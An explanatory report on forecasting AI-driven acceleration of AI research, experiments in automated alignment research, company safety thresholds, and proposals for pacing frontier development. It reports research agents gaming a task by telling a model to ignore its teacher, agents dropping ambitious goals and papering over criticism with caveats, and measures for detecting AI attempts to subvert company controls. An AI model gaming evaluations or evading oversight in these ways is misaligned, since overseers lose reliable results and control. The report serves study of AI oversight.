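Pass-through is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when efficiency rises by one per cent. Suppose that with each doubling of efficiency, the growth rate of efficiency rises by 20% and pass-through falls by 30%. After five doublings, efficiency is growing 2.5 times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities are growing at only 42% of their original pace.

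Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration could be narrow if developers lack the data to train AI for other practical work. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. The researchers admit that the division between narrow and broad acceleration is too clean, since a narrow one would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. An AI system built for narrow work might also discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would spread the gains more widely.

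### Temporary spurts

Even a narrow acceleration can stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider a process whose total cost is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI improves. If each part costs 50 units and AI makes one ten times cheaper, the total falls from 100 to 55, a saving of 45%. Making that part free would raise the saving only to 50%, because it now accounts for just 9% of the remaining cost.

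Suppose AI triples the efficiency of one half of the example laboratory's training process every month, while the other half stays the same.

| Month | Overall efficiency | Gain during the month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 times | 50% |
| 2 | 1.80 times | 20% |
| 3 | 1.93 times | 7% |
| 4 | 1.98 times | 2% |

The laboratory usually gains about 10% a month, so by the third month it is progressing more slowly than before. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first two months would predict a 34-fold gain in a year, but this process can deliver at most a doubling. If people kept improving the other half at the old rate, the laboratory would return to its old pace with a lead of less than eight months.

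Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and smaller gains in work such as designing new model architectures. A forecaster can predict a stall by separately tracking the resources each part of the research requires. Progress can speed up again if AI starts to improve the part that was holding it back.

### Checkable answers and judgement

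*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a rule for which tasks people can safely automate. AI must do the task more cheaply than a person, and people must be able to check the result at an acceptable cost, even if they don't understand how the AI produced it. Mathematical proofs meet both conditions. With thalidomide, by contrast, chemists could make the drug before biologists could check its long-term effects.

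*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. In research, writing the code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies is fuzzy.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the fuzzy, open-ended part of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of AI use. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

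The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When an AI reviewer criticised the work, they added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both agents used less than half of their AI budget. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

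Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have come out since. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using scores on checkable tasks to forecast the automation of whole research projects.

### Experiments in automated alignment research

In 2025, researchers automated individual steps of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Bowkis and colleagues cite AI agents that built test environments and others that monitored models for misbehaviour. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that 2025 experiments also showed AI could predict which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than experts.

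The agents that closed nearly all of the gap between a weak teacher and a strong student in April 2026 were working on a whole problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tested the agents' methods on mathematics and coding. The best method closed 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), but the second-best made coding performance worse. When the team tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

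The agents also looked for shortcuts. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. Wen and colleagues disqualified such entries.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had failed at open-ended research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model. Each training run took about 30 minutes, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours and shared their results. A method's score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if any of them failed to improve.

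For all ten problems, the leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. The methods therefore succeeded partly because people supplied a range of tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas on seven of the problems from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' advantage in cost is clearer, since an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

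The most ambitious test used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This suggests a model can help align a stronger successor. But Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its methods, and the audit covered only the ten known problems.

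### Why safety may be harder to automate

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that alignment researchers have to show that nobody can make a system do certain things, whereas capabilities researchers usually need to show that a system can do something. A score of 99.9% is excellent for most products, but a safety researcher needs to know what happened in the other 0.1% of cases, which amount to 1,000 failures a day if people use the system a million times a day.

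Researchers also can't safely measure whether a powerful AI system would cause serious harm if it had the chance, which is what they most want to know. They rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much it shows about that risk. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this makes fuzzy tasks more common in alignment than in capabilities research.

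Combining the evidence is another fuzzy task. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their failures are independent, all five miss it in 1 case out of 3,125. If half of each test's failures come from an assumption that all five share, all five miss it in about 1 case out of 10. AI researchers that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

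Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Later work corrects such errors in most sciences, but in alignment a company may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

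Capabilities and safety research both require judgement, but in different amounts. Suppose AI does the checkable work ten times as fast, and that this is 80% of the work in capabilities research but only 50% in safety research. If all projects within each field need the same mix of tasks, output per person rises 3.6-fold in capabilities research and 1.8-fold in safety research. The laboratory would need about twice as many safety researchers to restore the old balance between the two, or more if they duplicated one another's work.

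### Attack and defence

The same imbalance could arise between attackers and defenders. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that both sides benefit from AI that finds software flaws, so the balance depends heavily on whether defenders can use it before harmful uses spread.

Suppose an attacker and a defender start looking for the same flaw on the same day. Each takes ten days to find it and ten more to write an attack or a fix, and users then take 30 days to install the fix. The attack is ready on day 20 and everyone is protected on day 50, so users are exposed for 30 days. If AI makes both sides' work ten times as fast, the attack is ready on day 2 and everyone is protected on day 32, so users are still exposed for 30 days. If AI also uncovers ten times as many flaws, ten times as many are open to attack at once. Developers can avoid this by using the same AI to find and fix flaws before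 they release the software.

So far, public records do not show attackers gaining an advantage over defenders, since the number of exploited flaws has grown much more slowly than the number of known flaws.

Defenders face longer delays in biology. If AI cuts the time needed to design a pathogen from ten months to one, and does the same for its vaccine, defenders lose nine months of warning. If producing and distributing the vaccine still takes a year, their response time falls only from 22 months to 13. Attackers also have slow laboratory work to do, so faster design alone does not determine who benefits. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that AI could help defenders by predicting attacks, if forecasting proves easier to automate than weapons research.

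Better evidence is scarce. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no public benchmark yet measures the balance between attack and defence for AI agents that carry out the whole research cycle themselves.

### Can safety research keep pace?

In the optimistic case, companies can turn computing power into safety research. Wen and colleagues argue that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of research into hours. Automating well-defined problems would also free people to work on vaguer ones. Anthropic hopes that better ways for weak models to supervise strong ones could eventually make it possible to train AI to judge work on those vaguer problems too.

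Starting early matters because people have to design good tests before agents can use them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends preparing a list of safety research programmes and experimental protocols before automated researchers arrive. It also warns that a 30-fold speed-up in development could require at least 30 times as many hours of review. If AI did nine tenths of that review, people would still have three times as much to review as before.

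The pessimistic case is that easily measured work will pull ahead anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if capabilities improve twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to use AI systems at each level before stronger ones replace them. Competition also pushes companies to spend their human and AI labour on capabilities. Faster safety research can make up for the lost time:

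safety work per step in capability = speed-up of safety research ÷ speed-up of capabilities

If capabilities improve twice as fast and safety research goes 1.5 times as fast, each step in capabilities gets 75% as much safety work as before.

Chen and colleagues share this concern, although their results support the optimists. Their agents could try many ideas because each training run took half an hour. But some failures may appear only when an AI system works for days. If each test took three days, five agents running one test at a time would need 90 days instead of two to make 150 attempts. More chips would allow more tests at once, but each round would still take three days.

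The experiments support the optimists on problems that have trustworthy tests, but they don't show that computing power can replace judgement about which tests to trust. So the outcome for safety research depends on how much of it people can turn into checkable problems, and how quickly. The table combines measures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose with the expert grading that Kirgis and colleagues used.

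| Measure | Safety is keeping pace | Easily measured work is pulling ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift by team | Safety teams gain as much as teams that train new models | Safety teams gain much less |
| AI scores on research tasks | Safety and capabilities scores rise together | Capabilities scores rise faster |
| Defects in AI-generated research | The defect rate stays flat as output grows | The defect rate rises |
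| Expert grading of open-ended work | AI does equally well on safety questions | AI does well only on capabilities questions |

Uplift figures have the usual problems of self-reports, and benchmark scores may miss the fuzzy work. A more direct measure is how long researchers take to fix a newly discovered failure, compared with the time between models. Suppose the example laboratory used to release a model every 12 months and took eight months to develop a fix that held up on unseen tests. Now it releases a model every four months and takes five months to develop such a fix. Its safety research is faster than before, but each new model arrives before the last one's problems are solved.

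## Using a forecast in decisions about AI safety

A forecaster can turn a predicted pace into a deadline by comparing it with the time precautions take. Two recent cases at Anthropic suggest how long that can be. METR's assessment of the company took almost three months from start to publication. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. It reached that goal in October, after seven and a half months, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

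Laws take longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The table assumes that a law takes two years and that a capability index used to rise 16 points a year, as it did at the example laboratory.

| Precaution | Time needed | Points gained meanwhile at the old rate | At twice the rate | At five times the rate |
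|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | 3 months | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| New safeguard | 7.5 months | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| New law | 24 months | 32 | 64 | 160 |

If forecasters know roughly where a danger begins, they can work out when to start preparing:

latest start = (distance to the danger ÷ pace) − time needed

Suppose a dangerous ability appears 30 points above the laboratory's current model, and the safeguard against it takes 7.5 months to develop. At the old rate of progress, the laboratory reaches that level in 22.5 months, so it can wait 15 months before starting work on the safeguard. At twice the rate, it can wait less than four months. At five times the rate, the ability appears after 4.5 months, and the safeguard is three months late even if work starts today. To have the safeguard ready in time, the laboratory would have to limit its progress to three times the old rate.

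The time needed to develop a safeguard can also change. Anthropic had given itself until January 2027 and was only moderately confident of success, but it finished early with an automated system. If AI halved the time needed for the safeguard in the example, the laboratory could finish it just before the danger arrived, even with progress at five times the old rate.

### Anthropic's threshold

In their safety policies, AI companies promise to take extra precautions when certain thresholds are met. Anthropic has used version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, since 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace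 of progress, so that capabilities advance as far in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate.

Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen under those conditions. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling in pace, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. Cotra estimates that productivity would have to rise perhaps tenfold to double the overall pace.

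The rule covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, because measurements lag behind events. If the pace rises steadily from the old rate to twice that rate over a year, average progress for that year is only 1.5 times the old rate. If the pace keeps rising at the same rate, the average over the previous 12 months reaches twice the old rate six months later, when the current pace is already 2.5 times the old rate.

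Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then and that the public report understated the acceleration. The private figures were so close to two that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Still, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

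Anthropic's position then changed quickly. On 2 November, in documents for its stock market listing, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it said that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The last two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's expected progress.

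Cotra had already concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic was past the threshold. The measurements don't show whether this is true, since their range includes values above and below two. Relying on expectations avoids a long wait for better data, but outsiders can't check the result. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw some of the forecasts but could not publish them.

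Meeting the threshold leads mainly to closer monitoring. Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. In the earlier example, monitoring might show that the safeguard would be late, but it would not give the laboratory more time.

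### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own thresholds for automated research. The thresholds in the table come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Threshold based on pace | Threshold based on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the baseline, observed or expected | A model could replace all research staff at a competitive cost |
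| OpenAI | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than historical rates | A model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI also set a lower threshold, which a model would reach if it were as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The OpenAI thresholds in the table were for its critical level, at which it said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

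A company moving at twice its old pace would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's pace threshold. OpenAI's response is much stronger, but it could come late. If the example laboratory took three months to confirm that it was moving at five times its old pace, it would gain another 20 points in the meantime. The ability test could give an earlier warning if the company can recognise a superhuman researcher before seeing its results.

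### What outsiders need to know

Cunningham and colleagues name three kinds of data that would most improve forecasts. The first is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, because public estimates vary too much to show whether acceleration would sustain itself. The second is how companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI workers. The third is a direct measure of how much AI contributes, such as its share of technical advances.

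Decisions about safety also depend on whether people still understand and control the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation can narrow this gap because AI systems leave detailed records and a company can monitor them continuously, which most people would not accept for themselves. It can also widen the gap because fewer people know the code well enough to spot mistakes, and each decision may lead to a larger jump in capability.

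They propose 14 measures and recommend different ones to different organisations. The table shows some of the measures on oversight and the extent of automation.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Effort for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers, uses of computing power, share of spending on capital | How far AI is replacing people | Fairly low |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the important choices | Moderate |
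| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | How much AI can do without approval | Moderate |
| Attempts by AI to subvert the company's controls | Whether AI systems are resisting oversight | Higher |
| Reviews of errors that oversight missed | Whether human checks work | Highest |

No single measure is enough. For example, a company might use AI for more high-stakes decisions because AI has become reliable, but that explanation is much less likely if defects in AI-written research are rising at the same time.

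Companies have real reasons to keep some of this secret, such as Anthropic's worry that disclosure could help other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

But companies can often publish a result without the method behind it. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighs this drawback. Anthropic published its own record within two weeks.

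Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies report more sensitive data confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the industry. The totals would need to cover enough companies, because if there were only two, each could subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Companies that refuse to report could face legal pressure. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and suggests that Congress should see METR's full report.

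### Limits based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Pachocki had proposed basing such limits partly on perplexity. Companies would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

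Perplexity measures how uncertain a pretrained model is about the next word fragment. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely fragments, and the later models' to choosing among about 2.1.

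In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training in which models learn to solve problems by trial and reward. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference in scores is about a year's progress at the example laboratory's old rate.

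Kaplan also argues that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so their figures aren't comparable. A shared test might make the figures comparable, but companies would have to keep its text out of their training data.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a cap would slow a laboratory moving at twice its old rate to about its old rate, and one moving at five times its old rate to 2.6 times. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply so directly, since companies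 under a cap would put more effort into other kinds of training.

### Waiting periods and laws

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes limiting how soon a new model can help build the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing progress so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace overall.

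As a first step, Anthropic promised not to use a new leading model to improve future models for 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

The next table estimates the most that waiting periods could achieve. It assumes that the example laboratory produced one model a year before progress sped up, that faster progress means more frequent models, each improving on the last by the same amount, and that all work on the next model stops during the wait.

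| Pace with no waiting period | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 0.96 times | 0.86 times | 0.80 times |
| Twice the old rate | 1.9 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Five times the old rate | 4.2 times | 2.7 times | 2.2 times |

A fixed wait has little effect on slow progress but a large effect on fast progress. In Ord's terms, it sets a minimum generation time, so it would also prevent progress from becoming infinitely fast. The real effect would be smaller than the table shows, because people and older models would keep working. Companies could also train fewer models with larger gains between them. A law would therefore have to specify what counts as improving a future model. Lorica also asks what rules on self-improvement should cover.

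In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a delay of 14 days per generation hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes six more generations, so the total delay would be 84 days, about the length of METR's assessment. If each delay were 90 days, the total would be almost 18 months, enough time to build a safeguard like Anthropic's.

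Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic told investors in October that it would lose to rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. A company in that position has a strong incentive to interpret its own rules loosely, so outside enforcement matters even if its leaders are sincere.

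*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the three main proposals in Congress to regulate leading AI models, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, addresses pace most directly, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, the example laboratory would gain 24 points at the old rate, 48 at twice that rate or 120 at five times that rate. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but that requirement alone would not prevent them from using unreleased models in their own research. The FRONTIER Act would create a regulator but would not set binding federal safety standards.

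### The case against slowing down

Slower progress delays the benefits of AI. In his September essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He supports slowing down but opposes a pause, partly because it would delay AI's benefits and partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

The argument about rivals is strongest when one company or country slows down alone. Suppose the example laboratory leads a rival by 8 points and halves its pace while the rival carries on. The lead lasts a year if both had been moving at the old rate, six months if they had been moving at twice that rate, and ten weeks at five times. So a fast acceleration makes slowing down more useful for safety but harder to do alone. An agreement that covers the rival would remove this problem if each side could verify that the other was complying.

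Forecasts may also be wrong. A company could give up real benefits to avoid a danger that was still years away, but a forecast can be too low as well, as Greenblatt's was for 2026. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer measures that companies can reverse, such as a temporary wait, over permanent limits.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) weighs faster economic growth against the risk of human extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. A simple version of the calculation compares the gain in the value of life with everything people would lose:

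highest acceptable risk = gain ÷ (present value of life + gain)

Suppose a year of life is worth six times what a person spends in a year. In the middle column of the table, each doubling of income is worth the same amount. In the last column, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before.

| Rise in income from AI | Highest acceptable risk, equal value | Highest acceptable risk, falling value |
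|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 50 times | 39% | 14% |

If extra income quickly loses value as people get richer, enormous growth justifies little more risk than a tenfold rise in income, because people who are already rich gain little from more money but could still lose their lives. Jones finds that a technology that lengthens lives by curing diseases can justify more risk than one that only raises incomes, because longer lives don't lose their value in the same way.

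These figures compare AI with no AI at all, but most proposals would only delay it. Suppose people have 40 years left to live and AI would raise their incomes tenfold. With a one-year delay, they lose about a fortieth of the gain. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points, or 0.3 points if the value of extra income falls quickly as people get richer. If 1% of people die each year and AI would prevent half of those deaths, the delay would need to reduce the risk by up to another 0.5 points.

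The calculation counts only people alive today. Including future generations would justify a longer delay for the same reduction in risk. The hardest number to estimate is how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, which depends on what companies and governments do with the time.

### Choosing under uncertainty

The laboratory in the earlier example has models 30 points short of a dangerous capability and needs 7.5 months to prepare a safeguard. It could start work now or wait six months for better evidence about the pace of progress. The table shows how much its models would improve before the safeguard was ready.

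| Pace | Start now | Wait six months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 10 points | 18 points | Either choice is in time |
| Twice the old rate | 20 points | 36 points | Only starting now is in time |
| Five times the old rate | 50 points | 90 points | Both are too late unless progress slows |

Starting a safeguard now is at least as safe as waiting under every forecast, and if progress turns out to be slow, the main downside is having paid for it early. The same reasoning favours collecting data now on oversight and the pace of progress, and letting outside evaluators study models as soon as staff begin to use them. Companies should also work out in advance how they would slow down, since agreements with rivals take time to negotiate.

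Whether to slow down now depends on the forecast. A laboratory progressing at twice the old rate can finish the safeguard in time without slowing if the danger is 30 points away, but has to slow to 1.5 times the old rate if the danger is only 15 points away. The distance to the danger can therefore matter as much as the pace, and is often harder to measure.

The choice of limit also depends on the forecast. If progress runs at five times the old rate, the laboratory has to slow it to three times the old rate. A 14-day wait is too short even under the generous assumptions above, but a 60-day wait might be enough. A perplexity cap would be enough at Ivanov's central estimate, but not at the upper end of the range, where progress would continue at 3.75 times the old rate.

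A company that doesn't want to slow down yet can commit to slowing down if its progress exceeds a set rate. In two months, the index would rise about 3 points at the old rate, 5 at twice that rate and 13 at five times that rate. What appear to be versions of the same model can differ by almost 2 points, so two months of data could be enough to detect a fivefold acceleration but might not be enough to detect a doubling. After two months at five times the old rate, the laboratory would have 17 points left before the danger and 5.5 months of work left on the safeguard. It would then have to slow to about 2.3 times the old rate, which, according to the table, requires a wait of nearly 90 days for each model.
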